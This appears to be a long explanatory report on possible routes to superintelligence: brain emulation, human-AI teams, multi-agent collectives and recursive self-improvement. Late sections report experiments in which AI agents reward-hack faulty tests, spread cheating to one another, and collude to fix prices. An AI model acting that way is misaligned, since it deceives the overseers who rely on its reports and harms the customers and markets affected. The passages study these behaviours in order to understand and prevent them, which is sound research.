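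Eon had called the fly an "upload", and neuroscientists objected, as *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts. The company itself wrote that its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior. Two weeks after the announcement, another group showed that lifelike movement proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the group trained a network built on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training.

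Comparing a model's internal activity with that of a living animal is a better test. The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented in November 2026. The model connects the fly's nerve cord to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the virtual fly turn. This match is evidence for the model, but only for walking and turning.

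According to the web summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains of up to a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. As a demanding test of such a copy, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. Nobody has yet demonstrated an emulation that does.

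### How a copy could become superhuman

A perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original, but on faster hardware it would become a speed superintelligence. A mind running 1,000 times faster than the original would live through about 2.7 years in a day. It would also need 1,000 times the computing power, which for an emulation at the level of electrophysiology means 10²⁵ operations per second instead of 10²².

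A company that had scanned one excellent engineer could run a thousand copies, each with the engineer's full training. If each ran at 1,000 times normal speed, together they would do about 2,700 years of work a day. They would also share the engineer's blind spots, so they might all fail at the same problem. The copies could also test changes to their own brains on a spare copy and undo any that went wrong, which might eventually make them more intelligent as well as faster.

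### Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the social consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", arrive before any other AI can do most human jobs. Because copying an em costs very little, employers keep adding copies as long as each earns more than it costs to run. Competition between the copies then pushes wages down to roughly the price of their hardware and energy. Biological humans cannot live on such wages, so they depend on investments, charity or government support.

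In Hanson's scenario, most ems are copies of the few hundred most productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. Ems work most of the time. Many exist for only a few hours to finish one task, then end or retire. The economy doubles about every month, so people who own shares in it could become rich very quickly. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience it as a thousand years or more.

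Hanson assumes that governments mostly do not limit copying or set minimum pay, either of which could keep wages from falling this far. His assumption that emulation comes before AI is also weak, since AI has advanced much faster than brain scanning. But his argument about wages still applies to any worker that an employer can copy cheaply, including an AI.

### Would copies keep human values?

Emulation is attractive as a route to superintelligence mainly because the result starts as a person. Its makers would not have to specify human values, because the copy would inherit the memories, affections and conscience of the original. They could also choose to copy someone whom others trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during the critical period when AI becomes superintelligent.

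This works only if the copy is accurate in the ways that matter for character. An error in copying the brain's chemistry might leave a person's skills intact but weaken their empathy or self-control. Engineers who had copied the brain without understanding it might not notice.

Even an accurate copy might change over time. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind. Whoever owned the hardware could also pause, edit or delete the copy, so it would have little say over its own life. An employer could make small changes to many copies, keep the most obedient one and copy it a million times. Competition could also favor obedience without any editing, because employers would make fewer copies of workers who refused orders.

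Bostrom raised a different objection in his 2014 book. Emulation research might produce brain-like AI first, because a partial map of the brain could be enough to reveal the cortex's general learning method. In 2008 he and Sandberg had listed the use of partial results in AI as a benefit of the research, but by 2014 he worried that engineers would copy the brain's abilities without its human motives, and without understanding the machine well enough to control it. Even if emulation came first, someone would probably still build superintelligent AI afterward. Humanity would then face two risky transitions, although the emulations might help with the second.

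So far, AI has mostly helped brain emulation research, rather than the reverse. AI traces the neurons in brain scans, while AI companies have built their leading models without a connectome. This makes Bostrom's worry about spillover less pressing, but it also makes emulation less useful as a safeguard. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The first human copy will probably come well after the date by which AI developers hope to reach human level. Emulation could catch up if AI research slowed greatly, or if AI did most of the remaining work on emulation. But an AI able to do that work would already be very powerful before the first copied person could help control it.

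## Do people working with AI outperform either alone?

People usually perform better with AI than without it. On average, though, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two working alone.

### Early plans for amplifying intelligence

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described an "intelligence amplifier" in 1956. He regarded problem-solving as selecting a good answer from many possible ones. A person would state what counts as a good answer, and a machine would search far more candidates than the person could, as a crane lifts more than its operator can.

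In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that about 85% of his own thinking time went into preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over this work while people set goals and judged results, and he called this arrangement man-computer symbiosis. He expected it to be temporary, because machines would eventually do most thinking without people. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a program to augment human intellect. He argued that a person's ability depends on language, methods and training as well as tools, so people would have to change how they work to gain much from a computer.

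Vinge thought that combining people with computers was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments to encourage research.

### What people added to chess computers

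In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3.

"Freestyle" chess tournaments, which allowed any kind of help, began in 2004. Two amateurs rated 1685 and 1398 won a large one in 2005, using three ordinary computers and four chess engines. They beat teams with grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Both entries from the chess supercomputer Hydra went out early (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

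The amateurs could help their computers without being better at chess. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists several ways to do this. A player could notice where two engines disagreed and make both search deeper, stop an engine from wasting time on an obvious move, or prepare a trap for the opponent's engine. Players also knew when to distrust an engine because they knew its weaknesses, such as poor handling of blocked pawns.

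The size of the teams' advantage depends on how one measures it. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger engine from 2013 to compare 850 performances in the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by engines in computer-only events. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's choice of move, but slightly fewer than half of the best performances when he ranked them by the average size of their errors.

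The human contribution then shrank. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that an engine running alone on 32 processors finished first in the qualifying round of the sixth event, in 2007. By 2013 some players thought people no longer added anything in ninety-minute games, although they still did when they had a day for each move. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament by itself, and the best human-computer team came third.

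As chess engines improved, they disagreed less often, and their remaining weaknesses became harder to recognize. A person needed more time to improve on an engine's move and could introduce errors while trying. Human teammates can discuss who is better at what, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) points out that a player cannot do this with a neural network that does not explain its moves. A program now even decides which engine to trust, as Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes.

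Humans kept a role longest in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he could still out-research his opponents in 2017. In one game he played a move that people and engines had both missed because it at first appears to lose a piece. Neural-network engines have since removed most such chances. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports one ordinary win among the 120 games in the final that Edwards won. Ten players shared the title in the next final. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws in that final and only ten wins, all following the death of a player.

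These draws suggest that differences in skill between the human players hardly matter any more. They do not prove that people add nothing, because engines do not compete alone in these events, and if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, extra strength cannot show in the results.

For at least ten years after Deep Blue's victory, the best chess computers were stronger than any person but still had faults that a person could spot. Eventually the faults became too rare or too subtle for people to find.

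Other work may follow the same course at a different speed. Chess has fixed rules and an exact score, so an engine can practice against itself millions of times. A doctor's or manager's job includes many different tasks, and AI may overtake people in some of them long before it does in others. Success is also harder to define in these jobs than in chess, where the goal is to win.

### What experiments find on average

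*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

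This comparison is strict, because someone choosing between a person and an AI may not know beforehand which is better. Chance also inflates the higher of two measured averages, which slightly exaggerates the loss.

When participants chose from a fixed set of options, a person working with AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 above. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 measurements came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and AI filling in routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say.

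It mattered even more who was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding people reduced its score by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same experimental setup for different tasks, with these accuracy rates for two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
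| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who is good at a task may also be good at judging when the AI is wrong. Participants who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling the AI, and they overruled it too often when it was right.

The same pattern appears with generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. People with generative AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the two, or 0.20 below excluding eight outliers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so its results lag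 behind the newest models.

### Trials in programming, medicine and mathematics

In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, developers completed 26% more tasks when they had an AI assistant, and less experienced developers gained more, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The assistant was an early version of GitHub Copilot, which mainly suggested the next lines of code.

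METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with experts in early 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task, and when they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed AI had made them faster, so self-reports are poor evidence of productivity.

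METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole programming tasks. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

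Studies also define productivity differently. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. Developers can complete more tasks without producing better software. These programming trials can show whether AI helps developers, but none tested AI working alone, so they can't show whether developers still improve on what AI would produce without them.

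In a 2024 medical trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a model released in 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it gained little of that advantage.

Better-designed tools can help more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing a specialized AI agent's suggestions. Depending on the doctor, they then corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Doctors can also influence AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests in which a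 clinician's opinion, given with reasons, could move AI models toward a right or a wrong diagnosis. A doctor and an AI that have influenced each other are less useful as independent checks.

In mathematics, much of the recent evidence consists of finished work. Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and one batch of hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. These results show how much AI can now do, but they do not measure what mathematicians contributed or whether their help improved the work.

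### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher during practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that no one could use AI for. Another version gave hints designed by teachers instead of simply revealing answers. Students who used it improved more during practice and did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

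These students were still learning, but experienced professionals may lose skills too. In another 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The clinics did not assign AI at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis does not settle how generative AI affects long-term skill.

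Loss of skill could end the benefit of teamwork even if AI stopped improving. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths without AI will probably also notice fewer of the AI's mistakes. Loss of skill can also distort research. If developers become slower without AI, trials will show a larger benefit from AI even though they work no faster with it than before.

### When does amplification end?

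For any task, amplification ends when the AI alone does as well as the AI with people. Most trials cannot detect this point because they compare people with and without AI but do not test the AI alone.

A person who always knew when to defer to the AI would never make the result worse than the AI's own, so the losses in the experiments show that people often misjudge when to defer. To conclude that human help has no value left, researchers would have to find that even the best way of combining people and AI adds nothing, not just that one team did poorly. Even if a person can improve the result slightly, an employer may leave them out if the improvement takes a day and the AI finishes in a minute.

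Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as passing this test on all tasks, but set that definition aside. Chess shows that the test can be much harder to pass than beating the best individual human. Deep Blue beat the best individual player in 1997, but human-computer teams were still winning freestyle tournaments years later.

One of the group's reasons was that people would still have to judge which outputs are worth having. Mathematics partly supports this. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem matters, so someone has to decide which of several hundred new manuscripts deserve attention.

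However, AI could learn to do much of this judging. Choosing between chess engines also looked like a human task until a program took it over. A system trained on which theorems mathematicians had used and admired might rank new ones as well as a panel of mathematicians. The panel's advice would then no longer improve the ranking.

However well an AI predicted what people want, their actual wishes would remain the standard for judging its predictions. If it predicts that someone will want one thing and the person, fully informed, wants another, the prediction is wrong. But setting the standard doesn't add ability, just as a diner who orders a meal doesn't make the cook more skilled. The reply by Genewein and colleagues shows that people could still matter to a superintelligence's work, but not that their help would improve its performance, so the test still measures when amplification ends.

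In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) paraphrases the writer David Brin's similar proposal, in which computers supply processing power and people supply desires and aims. This works best where people can judge the result for themselves. Anyone can listen to a song and decide whether they like it, but to choose between two plans for an economy, they would need to know what each plan would do, and they might have to rely on the AI's predictions for that.

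## Can a network be more intelligent than its members?

A network can do things that none of its members could do alone. No single person could design and build an airliner, but a large company can. However, adding members does not reliably make a group more capable, whether they are people or AI agents.

### The global brain, firms and markets

Vinge thought that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent. In his 1993 essay, he compared the internet to a giant data processor with millions of intelligent parts, its human users. He also proposed treating a team that shares good software as a "combination organism". By 2010, he had noted that a network can include at most a few billion people, while its machines can keep multiplying. He still hoped that this route would let something like humanity guide further progress.

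The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen developed a similar idea under the name "global brain". He compares people and computers to neurons, and the links between them to synapses. Because a brain learns by strengthening the connections it uses, he and Johan Bollen proposed in the 1990s that the web could learn by strengthening the links that many readers follow. The web would then record which ideas belong together, even if no single reader knew it. Search engines and recommendation systems now do something like this. But evolution shaped the parts of a brain to serve one organism, while the users of a network have different and often conflicting aims, so a network can hold a great deal of knowledge without acting as one mind.

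Firms and markets already combine the knowledge of many people. Managers divide and assign the work in a firm, while prices do much of the coordinating in a market. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument that bureaucracies and markets are already a kind of artificial intelligence. But no existing organization is superintelligent by their definition, because a superintelligence has to outperform large organizations.

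### Testing the intelligence of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a common factor called general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

In one study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor explained 43% of the variance in scores, and the next explained only 18%. A second study by the same researchers, of 152 groups with two to five members each, gave almost the same figures. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually explains 30% to 50% of the variance.

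Each group in the first study also played checkers against a computer. The group's result correlated more strongly with its score on the common factor (0.52) than with its members' average intelligence (0.18). Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the group's most intelligent member (0.19). Factor scores were higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

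Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 14 studies covering 19 separate samples. Woolley and her co-authors found the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed. Across the studies that measured it, the factor's correlation with performance on other group tasks averaged 0.26, half the figure from the checkers games. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

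*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes further disagreement. Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that a group's intelligence is mostly the combined intelligence of its members. Woolley and her colleagues replied with an analysis of 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups, in which the collective intelligence factor again explained 44% of the variance. The analysis left out tests by other research teams, most of which had given different results. Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own data, from 85 students in 29 groups, fitted two factors better than one, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

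Even if the factor is real, it shows only that some groups are generally more able than others. To find out whether a group is more intelligent than its members, researchers would have to compare it with its best member on the same tasks.

### Why more people may not help

In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that people pulling a load together each pulled less hard than they did alone. Larger groups also need more coordination. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and fifty form 1,225.

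Shared mistakes are a further problem. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 75% of the time with 11 members and 98% with 101. If they all read the same misleading newspaper, extra votes add almost nothing. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula that statisticians developed for surveys:

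Effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between members' answers is 0.1, thirty members provide about as much information as eight independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, thirty members provide about as much as two independent ones, and even a million would provide no more than two.

Discussion can make members' errors more correlated, because people adopt the majority's answer. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. If one member of a hiring panel knows something decisive about a candidate, that person may not mention it, or may give way once the others agree.

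### Services, patchworks and group agents

Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that superintelligence might arrive as a collection of services. In his model, which he called "comprehensive AI services", separate systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing a program, and some of them develop new services. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. People would choose the goals and decide which services to combine. Critics reply that customers will want agents that plan and act for them, because assembling services by hand is slow. Companies have since built many such agents, which go beyond the bounded tasks Drexler described.

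*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) makes a related proposal that does not assume people will direct the combination. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze the trends. The first agent would then combine the results. Shared communication standards already let agents built by different companies find and use one another. People could also be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs that agents assign them.

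The argument for a patchwork is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialists. The argument also relies on the weaknesses of 2025 models, which could answer some PhD-level questions but made embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. If one model becomes good at nearly everything, general intelligence will appear in that model first, although businesses may still use networks of specialists for everyday work because they cost less.

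Genewein and colleagues extend the idea beyond the human level. They expect that many human-level AIs could form a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, whose aims and beliefs might differ from those of any member. People already form such groups. A company, for example, can pursue a strategy that few of its employees would choose.

There are two main ways to coordinate a network of AI agents. Under central coordination, one agent gathers information, makes a plan and assigns the work. It needs few managers because it can message every member directly. Under market-like coordination, agents buy and sell services, and prices or auctions direct the work without an overall plan. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls the result a "sandbox economy" and classifies such economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human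 economy. If nobody intervenes, AI agents will take part in the existing economy.

Copies of one model can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and they are less likely than people to have conflicting aims. But they also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A person who made that mistake would have caused a much smaller problem, because most colleagues would have done something else.

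Genewein and colleagues name two sources of collective intelligence in human organizations: working in parallel and combining different specialties. Copies of an AI system can clearly work in parallel. Giving them different instructions may provide some of the benefit of combining specialties, but nobody knows how much.

### What happens when developers add agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. Team members worked separately, under a coordinating agent, by debate, or by a mixture of coordination and debate. The last column of the table gives the range across these four designs, relative to the single agent's score.

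| Kind of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |

The average change was close to zero (−0.3%), but the individual results included large gains and losses. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can study regulations while another reads company filings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, each of which depends on the last. The teams divided the task anyway and used up their budget on messages about a recipe that a single agent could look up at once. Kim and colleagues also found that teams usually do worse when one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time,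 because there is less left to gain and coordination takes just as much work.

Larger teams show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the number of agents, reached a peak and then fell. Logical reasoning suffered most. With one model, accuracy dropped by 27% between one agent and eight. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents and also found the best accuracy at an intermediate size. Of the tasks that a system solved, it solved fewer than half consistently from run to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists the usual explanations for such limits: repeated work, too little diversity and coordination overhead.

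The number of tokens a team uses, meaning the fragments of text that its models read and write, depends on how the agents communicate. Kim and colleagues' teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, doubling the team roughly quadruples the total, and *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents pass on short summaries, which takes fewer tokens. In its tests, token use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the system.

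Debate between copies of the same model adds little. On hard multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that thirty debating agents gave no more variety of answers than one. On mathematical word problems, thirty debating agents were worth about two independent ones, compared with about six when each agent only rechecked its own answer. Rechecking also produced most of the accuracy gain that other researchers had credited to debate. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on what adding agents could achieve. Most of their models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

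Newer models coordinate better. Anthropic had between 10 and 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. With older models, the agents produced hundreds of conflicting changes to the code and never merged most of them. Some later models avoided conflicts by hardly working on the same files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, both shared files and merged most of its changes, but all the models still produced bad games.

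Anthropic also set 45 agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could share findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, about three times as many tokens per flaw. Much of this difference arose because the separate agents had to search assigned parts of the code, while the group could look anywhere. Within the assigned parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws the separate agents found.

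Groups of AI agents still have difficulty pooling information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and divided the facts so that the better option looked worse to each agent. Groups running its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. People often need a group because nobody can read everything, but an AI can often read all the relevant documents itself. In that case, using a group only adds chances to lose information.

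### Why a collective is harder to govern

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents may have no developer and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues point out that its abilities could grow gradually as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better program for distributing work among existing agents. They suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

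Responsibility is also harder to assign in a network, a difficulty Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". If agents from four companies each do their part of a job reasonably and the result is harmful, it may be unclear which company should have prevented the harm.

Some harmful behavior appears only when agents interact. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading one another's public listings. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this coordination.

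Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agent markets apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and having people check outputs before they affect the real world. This would limit the damage a collective could do but also remove much of the speed that makes agents worth using. Collectives are easier to oversee in one respect, because their members have to communicate and people can read messages more easily than they can interpret a model's internals. With thousands of agents, however, people would need other AIs to do most of the reading.

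### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how bad behavior spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they could not complete.

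When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they saw any teammate's work. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once agents could see a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated as well. Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled accepted. Agents also learn a method that works when they see the cheat, and rejecting it does not remove that information.

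Vaid then gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But no agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

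Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

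Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by warning others. In the large networks, their warnings kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, the effect of a warning depended on its timing. If the system had not yet judged the cheat, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Davide Paglieri and colleagues observed a similar problem in 2026 in a group of AI agents doing research. Some agents reported the cheating to the others and boycotted it, but according to Vaid they had no means of stopping it. Vaid's results suggest it might help if the system waited for hidden tests and warnings before accepting any work, and if honest agents could get an acceptance reversed. In Vaid's experiments, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so reversal alone would still leave most agents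 cheating.

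## How could AI that improves AI go far beyond human level?

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If they came to do most of it, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and AI might move far beyond human level with little further help from people. Better AI can do more research, but every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

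### More computing power and more AI workers

Computing power would grow even if AI did not improve AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware, spending and algorithms together increase effective compute tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer who can run one copy of an AI today could run more copies in ten years than there are people alive now.

There may be many automated researchers from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If an AI as good as an expert needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher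 or lower, but leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. If the 20 million grew tenfold each year, there would be 2 billion after two years.

In practice the number would probably grow more slowly. A more capable AI may need more computing power per copy, and developers use much of their computing power to train models and run experiments.

Extra copies also don't make any single AI more intelligent. To do that, developers train larger models on more data, and the results have followed fairly regular "scaling laws". Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that ten times as much computing power reduced a language model's prediction error by only about a tenth. It is hard to say what this means for practical abilities. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could make abilities grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

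More computing power may not be enough without new methods. A program that tries every possibility fails at almost any realistic task, however fast its computer. Chess engines play well because they ignore most possible moves. Today's language models stop learning when their training ends and still have trouble with very long tasks and planning. Letting a model think for longer helps only up to a point. Researchers may solve these problems by adding to current methods, or they may need a different architecture. AI that did research could also look for the missing methods.

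### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at all intellectual activities, because designing machines is one of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion might not happen, because ideas may become harder to find or one slow part of the work may hold up the rest. Good's reasoning shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large.

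In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI above human level can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, each later AI can do the same. After fifty generations, the result would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers had in mind an AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

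Without the assumption, the same process can level off almost at once. Suppose the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

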